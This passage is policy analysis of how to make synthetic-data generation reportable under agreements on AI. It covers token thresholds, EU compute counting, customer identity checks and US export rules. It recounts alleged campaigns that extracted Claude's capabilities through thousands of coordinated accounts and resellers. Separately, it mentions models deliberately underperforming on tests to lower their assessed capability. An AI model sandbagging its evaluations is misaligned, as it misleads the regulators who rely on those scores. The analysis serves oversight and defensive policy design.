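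One advantage of reporting money is that banks, auditors and tax offices also keep records of it. But the same text costs very different amounts depending on whether a company buys it or generates it. On the day DeepSeek described, its chips would have cost $87,072 to rent, while its input and output at R1's full price would have brought in $562,027. A customer paying that price would therefore declare more than six times as much as a company generating the same text for itself. Costs also fall quickly. At 50 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis puts the chip cost of a million tokens at $4.38 on the H100, but its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives $0.34 for the slightly newer chip. A dollar threshold would let through more text every year unless somebody kept lowering it.

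Stored bytes are easy to measure on a disk but almost useless as a threshold, because the text from the whole job fits on a memory card. Compression shrinks it further, and encryption makes it look like any other file. A company could even delete the text, keep only the prompts, the model and the random numbers used in generation, and regenerate the same solutions later, though this takes some care because small differences between chips can change the text. Until the company needed the data, it would take up almost no disk space.

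### How the European Union counts generation

The European Union (EU) already asks some companies to count the computation behind synthetic data. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider then has to assess and reduce the risks. A recital in the Act, an introductory passage that explains the rules, lists the generation of synthetic data among the activities that count towards this total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to do it:

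- If a model trains on synthetic data that isn't public, the provider adds the operations that generated the data, including any it threw away. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts all 100.
- It doesn't count the operations behind publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.
- It doesn't count failed experiments in generating data, or the original training of a teacher model.
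- Its estimate may be off by up to 30%, but it must write down its assumptions.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has had the power to inspect these models and fine their providers since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The example job would add 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP to a model's total, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold of 10^25. Reaching that threshold through generation alone would take about 135 trillion tokens from the same model. Counting generation makes more difference when the limit is lower, as in the MIRI draft treaty, where monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP. Generating the 200 billion Llama tokens in the earlier example takes about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the draft treaty counted generation the way the EU does,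 the total for the small training run in that example would be about 17 times the monitoring threshold.

This would close part of the gap, but like Cankaya's suggested duty to commit training data, it would miss text that is still in storage. The exemption for public data would also let a company subtract the generation of a dataset from its total by publishing it, although the data would be just as useful for training.

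Erben and colleagues, who also wrote for the JRC but don't represent its views, recommend excluding reusable synthetic data from the total entirely. They think it resembles a human-written dataset because a company can store it and use it to train quite different models. They also doubt that auditors could tell which model generated a given dataset. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many from companies that don't disclose how much computation they use. In their view, a company that generates its own data should not have to report more than one that buys the same data.

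They make an exception for data that depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It spent about 540 times as many operations choosing each move as learning from it, and the moves would have been worth much less to any other program.

These are good reasons not to count a stockpile toward a particular training run, and they strengthen the earlier case for declaring data when a model writes it.

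### When a thousand examples are enough

The main objection to any count of volume is that the most valuable datasets can be tiny. Muennighoff and colleagues (*s1: Simple test-time scaling*, 2025) collected 59,000 questions, with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini, and picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on those 1,000, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Training on a random 1,000 gave worse results, and training on all 59,000 gave little improvement over the chosen set. That set comes to a few million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the 100-billion-token job.

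Larger sets serve other purposes. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach R1's style of reasoning to smaller models. Erben and colleagues cite a synthetic set of school mathematics that raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the computation of its original training. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, a collection for training models from scratch, includes about 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, many of them from web pages that a fairly small model had rephrased. A rule based on volume alone would be hard to defend, because it would treat Nemotron-CC as hundreds of thousands of times more important than the thousand examples.

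Still, the thousand examples worked because the model had already trained on trillions of tokens. Erben and colleagues say that such techniques in general need enough earlier training to build on. A small set can bring out and sharpen abilities that a model mostly has, but nobody has trained a capable model from scratch on a few million tokens. Volume remains a reasonable measure of a stockpile meant for training new models. No reporting threshold is likely to catch the small sets, which a person could send by email.

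A better rule would combine volume with the teacher's capability. The benchmark scores suggested earlier for defining risk classes could also set a weight for each model. Output from a model no better than the best open-weight one might have a weight of 1, since anyone with enough chips can produce similar text, and output from the most capable models a weight of 100. One billion tokens from a leading model would count as much as 100 billion from an open one. These numbers are only illustrative, and choosing real ones would involve a lot of guesswork, but regulators already ask for the teacher's identity. According to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*, companies must say whether they trained on synthetic data and name the models that generated it.

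FLOP can't replace these weights. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, so it needs about 11 times as many operations per token as R1, yet R1 is much better at mathematics. A FLOP threshold would also gradually stop covering the best teacher models as algorithms improve.

The weights have weaknesses too. Erben and colleagues note that developers can deliberately make a model do badly on a test, which would lower its weight here. The weights also ignore filtering, which can make a modest model's stored data better than its score suggests. A declaration could reveal this by giving the number of tokens written before filtering as well as the number kept. If two jobs each store a billion tokens from the same model, but one selected them from 100 billion, that job's data is probably better.

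## What counts as one job, and where the threshold falls

A threshold also needs an aggregation rule for which accounts, sites and months to add together before comparing the total with N. Without one, a company could open a thousand accounts and generate almost a thousand times the threshold without exceeding it on any one of them. Anthropic's published figures on companies it accuses of copying its Claude models are detailed enough to test how much this rule matters.

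### Defining a job

The earlier definition of a generation job, model runs under one controller for one purpose, leaves several details for negotiators to settle.

The controller should be whoever decides what happens to the text, together with any companies it owns or hires. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows why whoever typed the prompts is a worse choice. It alleges that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, forwarded some customer requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude, passed the answers off as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. The customers wrote the prompts, but Moonshot built the collection, so Moonshot should declare it. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts that resellers had saved from their users' conversations with Claude. The resellers would declare the job because SenseTime generated none of the text,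 and both sides would declare the sale.

Companies could declare the purpose of a job by choosing from a short list of codes, such as answering end users, the company's own work, testing models and producing training data. The threshold should apply to the total across all codes, or a company could stay under it by splitting one job among several codes. A company would have to amend its declaration before training on text it had saved for another reason.

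The sum should also cover every model used for a job. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that MiniMax, another of the accused companies, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If each model had its own count, the count for that traffic would have restarted from zero. Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) allegedly had another American company's model solve hacking exercises while Claude graded the answers, so neither provider saw the whole job. Using several models is also normal, and Microsoft says more than 10,000 customers have done so on Foundry, its platform for running AI models.

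A rolling twelve-month period seems best. A calendar year would split a job that runs over New Year, and a monthly limit of 10 billion tokens would allow 9 billion every month, or 108 billion a year.

### What goes in a declaration

The provider can fill in only about half of a useful declaration.

| Field | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Provider |
| Start and end dates | Provider |
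| Tokens read and written, including hidden reasoning | Provider |
| Form of the output (text, grades, token probabilities) | Provider |
| Accounts used | Customer; the provider sees its own accounts and must infer which belong together |
| Controller and its owners | Customer; the provider has the name on the account, which may be false |
| Purpose | Customer; the provider can sometimes infer it |
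| Tokens kept after filtering | Only the customer |
| Where the text is stored and who else receives it | Only the customer |
| Output obtained from other providers | Only the customer |

Two forms with a shared job number would make sense. The provider would file the first from its billing records, and the customer would file the second. If the customer never files, the authority still learns that somebody generated the text.

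Purpose is the hardest field to infer because a single request reveals little about it. Anthropic cites a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which anyone might send. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A provider that looks at accounts one at a time would miss this pattern.

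### The same traffic, by account and by controller

Anthropic counts "exchanges", each a request and its answer, and doesn't publish how many tokens they contain. The calculations below assume 2,000 output tokens per exchange.

Google's figures allow a rough check. Its developer interface handled 85 billion requests in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pichai opens Cloud Next 2026 with $240B backlog, 750M Gemini users* (2026). The investor Tunguz quotes Google as saying at about the same time that its customers' direct traffic exceeded 10 billion tokens a minute. If both figures describe the same service, an average request involved about 5,300 tokens. At DeepSeek's mix of reading and writing, about 1,100 of them would be output. Companies that collect training data tend to ask for long worked answers, so 2,000 output tokens per request looks reasonable, but the true number could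 be several times higher.

| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Output tokens per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February report) | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | 1.3 million |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 3,500 | 43,000 | 86 million |
| Zhipu, ten days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 5.6 million |
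| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 530,000 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 110,000 |

The average account in every row falls far short of even a 1-billion-token threshold. Alibaba's accounts come closest, at less than a tenth of it, and that figure is probably too high because it counts only the 3,500 accounts behind the busiest day. Anthropic also describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second pool that took over after Anthropic banned the first. Dividing by 5,000 gives an average of 60 million tokens. Because these are averages, a few heavily used accounts may still have passed 1 billion.

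Adding up everything each company generated gives a very different result. Alibaba generated about 302 billion output tokens. Moonshot generated 46 billion over the same three months (from 23 million exchanges), MiniMax 26 billion, and DeepSeek 24 billion in just 14 days of July. Zhipu generated 6.8 billion over 17 days, and Xiaomi generated 0.8 billion. Every company except Xiaomi therefore exceeds a 1-billion threshold, four exceed 10 billion, and only Alibaba exceeds 100 billion.

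Halving the assumption to 1,000 tokens changes none of these results. Doubling it to 4,000 would put Xiaomi over 1 billion and Zhipu over 10 billion. Alibaba's average account would reach 1 billion only at about 23,000 output tokens per exchange.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch single accounts wouldn't work either. Catching Moonshot's average account would require a threshold of about 110,000 tokens, which anyone could reach by asking 56 long questions. OpenAI (2025) says 4 million developers have built something with its models. A large share of them would presumably have to declare.

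These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the counts. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that Alibaba had no comment when Bloomberg asked about an earlier version of the charge. American security agencies have since made similar accusations. The comparison doesn't depend much on who was behind the accounts, because traffic from any customer with thousands of accounts would look small if each account were examined separately.

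### Deciding which accounts belong together

Anthropic linked accounts mostly through technical traces. In the February cases, it relied on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and sometimes what other companies had seen on their own systems. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in coordinated bursts. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Alibaba's accounts shared a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning, which helped tie them to one operation.

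This kind of evidence can also link unrelated customers. Some of Alibaba's accounts had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same resellers serve several companies. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests for training data with those of unrelated customers. Counting every account separately would miss the job entirely, but treating the whole network as one controller would blame a company for text that other customers ordered and might make a small business appear to be part of a huge job.

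Account counts for the same company also vary widely. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* (2026). That is about 1,150 exchanges per account. The average in the September report is dozens of times higher, although the two periods overlap and some exchanges may appear in both totals. A rule based on the number of accounts would treat these as two quite different kinds of activity.

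A provider should probably report confirmed and suspected links separately. The authority would apply the threshold to both totals, and a customer could contest a suspected link before it counts. Identity checks when accounts open would let providers confirm more links. Only the authority could add up jobs that a controller spreads over several providers, because each provider sees only its own part.

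People who want to stay under a threshold will spread a job across accounts, subsidiaries, providers or months, or hide it among ordinary requests. Deliberate splitting should itself be a violation, just as American banking law bans breaking up cash deposits to avoid a report. An investigator could then prove a violation without proving what the text was for.

### How many honest customers would have to declare

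Very large customers are common. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in a year, and more than 2,000 had passed 100 billion. These figures include the text that models read, so they need to be converted to output tokens. At DeepSeek's ratio of input to output, 100 billion output tokens correspond to about 460 billion tokens processed.

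On those figures, raising the threshold from 100 billion to 1 trillion cuts the number of customers above it to about a quarter. If the number falls steadily in between, roughly 800 customers would be above 460 billion. Estimates for lower thresholds are less certain. The number falls faster at higher thresholds. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives 330 customers above 1 trillion and 35 above 10 trillion, or about a ninth as many. The ranges below apply both rates of change to smaller customers.

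| Yearly threshold (output tokens) | Accused companies above it, by controller | Google Cloud customers above it (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Zhipu | 13,000 to 40,000 |
| 10 billion | Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek | 3,200 to 4,200 |
| 100 billion | Alibaba | About 800 |

The top of the first range is probably too high. Microsoft's Foundry has only a little over 40,000 paying customers of any size, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. But Google is one provider among several, and its traffic is growing fast. Microsoft expected more than 300 Foundry customers to process over 1 trillion tokens this year. Adding the providers together would count some customers twice, but a 10-billion threshold could easily produce ten thousand declarations worldwide.

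Some made-up but realistic cases show who these customers might be:

- An online shop translates ten million product descriptions of 100 words into ten languages. That takes about 13 billion output tokens.
- An insurer has a model read ten million letters and write 200 tokens of notes on each, for a total of 2 billion. Most of the work is reading, so the output is small for the size of the job.
- A university tests a model on 10,000 questions, with 20 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. This also comes to 2 billion.

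A single programmer can pass a threshold. The heaviest token user at OpenAI uses about 100 billion a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Output may be a tiny share of that, because coding agents, programs in which a model writes and tests software by itself, reread long files at every step. But even a 2% share would be 24 billion output tokens a year.

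The university's test is the most awkward case because it produces a large set of reasoned answers marked right or wrong, the kind of data a company would want for training. The same files could be used for testing or training, so the authority would have to rely on what the university says it will do with them.

With so many honest declarers, crossing the threshold would be very weak evidence of wrongdoing. If Anthropic had as many customers of this size as Google, the four companies above 10 billion would be about one in a thousand of those customers. Most customers should therefore be able to file little more than a purpose code, and only those who keep output for training should have to file the full declaration. A cheat could file the wrong code, but an inspector could prove the statement false if the text later turned up in a training set.

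Of the three thresholds, 10 billion tokens, counted by controller, looks like the best compromise for customers, but it is still quite high. Anthropic says that in its research, distillation brought significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and Xiaomi's entire campaign was under 1 billion tokens on the assumption used here. The capability weights suggested earlier would raise Xiaomi's total, but they would also raise the total of every honest customer using the same Claude models.

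### Companies that generate for themselves

The AI companies themselves probably generate the most text. Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. They also generate text to test models, write software and run reinforcement learning. None of this involves an outside customer, so the same company would fill in both forms.

A volume threshold has little effect here because every large developer would pass it almost immediately. OpenAI was handling 6 billion tokens a minute for developers in 2025. If 22% of that was output, the same capacity could generate 100 billion tokens in about 75 minutes.

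Reinforcement learning alone can reach these volumes. Its output is easy to calculate:

*output tokens = problems per step × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt × steps*

As an illustration, a run with 512 problems per step, 16 attempts at each, 10,000 tokens per attempt and 1,000 steps would generate about 82 billion tokens. Much of that text would be failed attempts, and Erben and colleagues argue that data that depends on a model's current state may be worth little to another model. But a developer can save the successful attempts and train a new model on them.

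Developers should therefore report all their generation every month, without any threshold, in a form that has to add up:

*total output = answers to customers + staff use + testing + reinforcement learning + data production*

Whenever the company saves text from one of the other categories for training, it would report that amount again as a transfer into its training data. This matters most for answers to customers, because a company that trains on them gains a large dataset without starting a generation job, and a rule covering only unusual jobs would miss it.

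The sum resembles the balance that chemical inspectors calculate, but it is easier to fake because the developer supplies every number. The developer could call data production "testing" and the total would still be correct, or it could leave a job out of both sides of the sum. Catching the omission would require an independent measurement of how much the machines had generated.

### Reporting before, after or on suspicion

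If large jobs required notice in advance, an undeclared one would be a violation whatever its purpose. Developers could give such notice fairly easily because they have to schedule their big runs, but customers would find it harder. Pichai says Google's existing cloud customers are exceeding their commitments by more than 50%, which suggests that many of them can't predict their own use well. A translation company, for example, shouldn't have to wait five days because a client sent more work than expected.

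Monthly returns suit customers better, but they can come too late. If returns were due on the 15th of the following month, a ten-day job that ended on 10 July would not be reported until 15 August. Training took 18 days in the earlier example, so it could be over by then. Providers could shorten the delay by notifying the authority within a day or two of any controller crossing the threshold. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba would have generated almost 6 billion output tokens daily and crossed a 10-billion threshold on the second day. Early notice works only if the provider has already linked the controller's accounts.

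Reports based on suspicion can catch jobs that are too small for either of these, such as Xiaomi's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already do something similar voluntarily, sharing information about distillation attempts that break their terms of service, according to Eastland. Detection can also be fast. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

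But suspicion reports depend on what a provider wants to find. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to look for competitors copying its models. A provider has less reason to investigate a well-paying customer that isn't a competitor, and it is unlikely to report itself. An agreement would probably need all three duties: advance notice of developers' own large jobs, threshold notices and monthly returns for customers, and suspicion reports at any volume.

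## Cloud customer checks as groundwork for generation reports

Threshold notices and monthly returns work only if the provider knows who its customers are. Often it has little more than a name, an email address and a payment card, and a reseller can supply those for thousands of accounts. The United States has written two sets of rules to make companies that rent out computing power find out more about their customers. The Commerce Department proposed the first in January 2024 and seems never to have finalized it. The second has been in force since 19 November 2026. Both are meant to identify who is behind an account, though neither concerns generated text.

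### What a provider would need to find out

Suppose a company in Singapore opens ten accounts with a model provider and generates 2 billion tokens on each. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns it, and a manufacturer in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The Singapore company also resells some of its access to two smaller firms. To report this properly, the provider needs:

1. **A verified customer.** Checking the company against an official register shows that the ten accounts belong together.
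2. **The ultimate owner.** Otherwise the manufacturer could set up a second subsidiary and start again from zero.
3. **The resellers' customers.** The text sold on belongs in the smaller firms' totals, and only the Singapore company knows how much each of them generated.
4. **Records that last.** A rolling twelve-month threshold needs at least a year of them. Since someone might train on the text much later, five years or more would be safer.

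The authority also needs to recognise the same company in reports from different providers. An AI agreement could adopt the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators already use for this purpose. Its public register lists the parents of many companies.

### The 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, mainly targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers. It applied to "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out computing on which customers can run software they choose.

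American providers would have had to run a customer identification programme to determine which customers were foreign, verify their identities, and record their addresses, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses. For companies, they would also have identified the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who held at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. They would have kept these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Foreign resellers would have had to run similar programmes, and American providers would have had to stop dealing with those that didn't.

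The provider would also have had to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign person was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and described the training run, including the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates. The department left the exact definition of such a model for later. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which called for these reports, used an interim threshold of 10^26 operations.

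Cloud companies and trade groups objected that finding foreign customers would in practice mean checking every customer, and that customers who disliked this could move to foreign competitors. They also said that providers often can't see what customers run on rented machines. This last objection matters most for generation reports, because a provider that doesn't inspect its customers' work may never learn that one of them is training a model or generating a dataset.

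President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identification programme was based on an older order from Trump's first term, but no final rule appears to have followed. *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that in June 2026 two members of Congress were still proposing to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, which suggests that no broad reporting duty existed.

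The ownership test is useful, but it would miss five partners with 20% each unless one of them clearly had control. A bigger limitation is that the proposal covered only rented machines. Someone who sends prompts to Claude can't install software on Anthropic's computers, so the proposal would probably have missed all the accounts in Anthropic's complaints.

### The November 2026 rule

American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but for years these companies could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. BIS (2026), the bureau that also collects American companies' chemical declarations, says its new rule will stop companies from using such rentals to get around the existing restrictions.

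The rule measures computing capacity in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The trigger is a combined TPP of more than 12 million. National Law Review converts this to 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s, and the press has generally rounded the H100 figure to 750.

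The rule restricts companies with headquarters in Macau or in one of the more than twenty countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also looks through to the ultimate parent, so the Singapore company in the example would count as Chinese. A sale of chips then works like this:

1. A seller plans to ship advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States.
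2. It obtains details of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers.
3. If it knows that the data centre will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP, it needs a licence. BIS decides each application individually.
4. If the data centre can't or won't supply the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping.
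5. If the data centre later takes on restricted customers above the trigger, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and whoever holds them needs permission.

The fourth step is worth copying in a generation agreement. A provider that can't identify who is behind a large job would have to treat it as reportable, so it would no longer benefit from not knowing. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) already advises data centres to be wary of opaque resellers and to write audit rights into their contracts.

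The rule also covers some customers from outside the restricted countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it applies when such a customer trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. Providing models might include selling answers from a model that runs on rented chips abroad, although the law firms' summaries don't make this clear. If it does, this is the closest the rule comes to controlling generation. An AI company serving Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia might then fall under the rule, but one serving them from Virginia would not, because chips that stay in the United States haven't been exported.

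One exception depends on what the chips produce. Data centres may serve "commercial recommender systems", which choose what products or posts to show people, if the supplier files a report naming the customer and the capacity. Systems that generate new text, images or software don't qualify. BIS therefore distinguishes generation from other uses, but it relies on what the customer and supplier tell it.

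The rule's monthly reports record hardware shipments, not what cloud customers do. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, except where the recipient or its parent is headquartered in the United States. In that case, the supplier files a report by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

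### How the rule adds up capacity

The previous section's problem with accounts also arises with data centres. The rule adds together "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share work as a single pool, even if their only link is digital. An operator therefore can't avoid the trigger by spreading a customer's work across three of its connected buildings.

But unconnected operators would apparently have separate totals. A restricted company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten operators and stay below the trigger at all of them. It could not use more than half of any data centre's computing, because BIS says that an older control already applies in that case. Splitting the work like this would seriously slow down a large training run but hardly affect text generation, for the same reason that a bandwidth cap does not prevent generation.

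The law firms also describe the total differently. Katten tells data centres to track capacity for each customer group, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes counting the access that restricted companies receive at a site. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each are both below the trigger on the first reading, but may exceed it together on the second. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies raise the aggregation method in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027. A generation agreement with a similarly vague rule would produce reports that could not be compared.

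### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip doesn't obviously involve any of these, because the chip stays where it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this view in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

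BIS now says that part of the restriction has existed since 2023, when a rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS reads this as covering chips in a third country if a Chinese company is their main remote user. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data centres contestable.

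They have good reason to contest these claims. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) quotes BIS as writing in October 2023 that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response", which is hard to reconcile with BIS having just banned the practice. According to WilmerHale, BIS also lobbied for a new law on remote access, apparently because it assumed it needed one.

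The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to the activities that the 2018 act covers, which it defines as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate referred it to its banking committee, which already had a version from two Republicans and two Democrats, according to the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

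The bill had not become law as of 18 November, according to WilmerHale. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) suggested in July that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. If it does not become law, either on its own or as part of the defence bill, before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The rule's duty on chip sellers to learn about a data centre's customers will probably survive, because attaching conditions to the sale of a chip is ordinary export control. The demand on existing data centres looks weaker. Those already serving restricted companies above the trigger have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, but WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

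An international agreement should require states to put the duty in a statute, because a provider that doubts the government's authority to demand customer records has a reason to delay handing them over. Other governments may also object, as China's foreign ministry did when it called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised countermeasures, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. This complaint would have less force under a treaty, because each state would impose the checks on its own companies, as with chemicals.

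### What the two rules would record

The table compares both rules with the declaration fields from the previous section. The entries for the November rule include the information that sellers must obtain, even if they never send it to BIS.

| Field in a generation declaration | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and its owners | Yes, for foreign customers | Ownership or control from a restricted country |
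| Accounts used | Yes, but no rule for adding them together | No |
| Customers of resellers | Yes, through the reseller's own programme | Partly, through the data centre's checks |
| Model and version | Only a large model in training | No |
| Start and end dates | Only for a reported training run | No, only shipment dates for some chips |
| Amount | Operations in a reported training run | Capacity available, not capacity used |
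| Purpose | Only large-scale training | Training or providing models for restricted companies; recommender systems |
| Tokens read and written | No | No |
| Form of the output | No | No |
| Tokens kept, where they are, and who else has them | No | No |
| Output from other providers | No | No |

The two rules could supply most of the information in the top three rows. The rest of a declaration would have to come from new records, because a company that rents out chips may not know how many tokens they produce. The customer runs the model, holds the usage records, and is the "provider" for the purposes of a generation report, so the duty to count tokens would have to fall on the customer. The rental company could confirm the customer's identity and how many chips it rented.

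Both rules also leave out domestic users. The 2024 proposal called for verifying only foreign customers, and the November rule does not cover American companies that generate data for themselves. An agreement between rivals would have to cover domestic users too, especially the big AI companies' own machines.

### How much text fits under the trigger

A cluster below the 12 million TPP trigger can still generate a very large amount of text. The table estimates how much clusters just below the trigger would generate in 30 days, using the generation speeds given earlier and the usual conversion from operations to tokens.

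| Chips | Model | Basis for the speed | Output tokens a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta's figures | 120 billion |
| 757 H100s | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's whole service, including reading prompts | 2.1 trillion |
| 757 H100s | DeepSeek-R1 | LMSYS | 5.5 trillion |
| 757 H100s | DeepSeek-R1 | Formula only | 8.0 trillion |
| 333 B200s | DeepSeek-R1 | NVIDIA | 3.2 trillion |

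The second row uses DeepSeek's results on H800s, which have the same processing performance as H100s. The LMSYS figure is a reasonable guess for a bulk job with short prompts. At that speed, the cluster would pass the suggested threshold of 10 billion tokens in about 80 minutes. In 40 hours, it would match the earlier estimate of 302 billion tokens for everything Alibaba allegedly took from Claude. After three months, it would have generated more text than Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

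Lowering the trigger wouldn't solve this. A single H100's share of that output reaches 10 billion tokens in six weeks, so a capacity threshold equivalent to the token threshold would cover nearly everyone who rents an advanced chip for long. Capacity is also a rate, so someone who rents 100 chips for eight months can generate as many tokens as someone who rents 800 for one month, but only the second would exceed the trigger.

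Clusters of different chips can have nearly the same TPP but process very different numbers of tokens. Based on the SemiAnalysis peak figures given earlier, 222 of Nvidia's B300s would process 3.4 times as many tokens as 757 H100s, though both clusters are just below 12 million TPP.

The trigger would also be too high for the MIRI draft treaty, which allows at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. BIS wasn't trying to enforce such a treaty. The useful part of its rule for generation reports is the customer check, which an agreement could require at a much lower level of use.

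### Identity checks for buying answers from a model

Most customers of the large AI companies don't rent chips. They send prompts through an interface and pay per token, as the accounts in Anthropic's complaints did. The Cloud Security Act, the bill IANS describes, concerns reports by cloud providers and would leave them voluntary. The Remote Access Security Act doesn't itself require identity checks. It might let BIS require them, since it covers remote access to controlled software as well as chips, but BIS would first have to treat the models as controlled items. The November rule instead removes the Biden administration's export category for model weights.

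Some companies check identities anyway. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify their identity with a government identity document before using some of its most advanced models through its interface. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it harder to open thousands of accounts, although a reseller can pay people to lend their documents.

China's law goes further. Its "deep synthesis" rules, in force since January 2023, cover generated text and require services to verify users' real identities, for instance by phone number or identity card. The rules are meant to trace people who publish unlawful content, and they don't require anyone to add up tokens. Still, they suggest that nationwide identity checks are practical, and that a state that would have to join an agreement already accepts them.

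Rules elsewhere mostly concern hardware. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS also requires customer checks inside China, where its licence conditions of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, oblige recipients of certain chips to screen for unauthorised remote users.

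An identity rule for model access would have to start at a low volume. Based on the earlier estimates, a threshold of 100 million output tokens per account would miss the average account in every campaign that Anthropic describes. Checking every business or developer account when it opens would be simpler. At an illustrative price of $2 per automated document check, checking OpenAI's 4 million developers would cost about $8 million. Tracing company owners would cost far more per customer, but providers could wait to do that until a customer's linked accounts reached, say, 1 billion tokens in a year.

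People who use a model for ordinary chat could probably stay anonymous, as long as the provider limited each account's output. At a limit of 1 million output tokens a year, someone would need 10,000 accounts to reach the 10-billion-token threshold. One reseller in Anthropic's report ran twice that many, so the provider would still have to look for accounts that act together.

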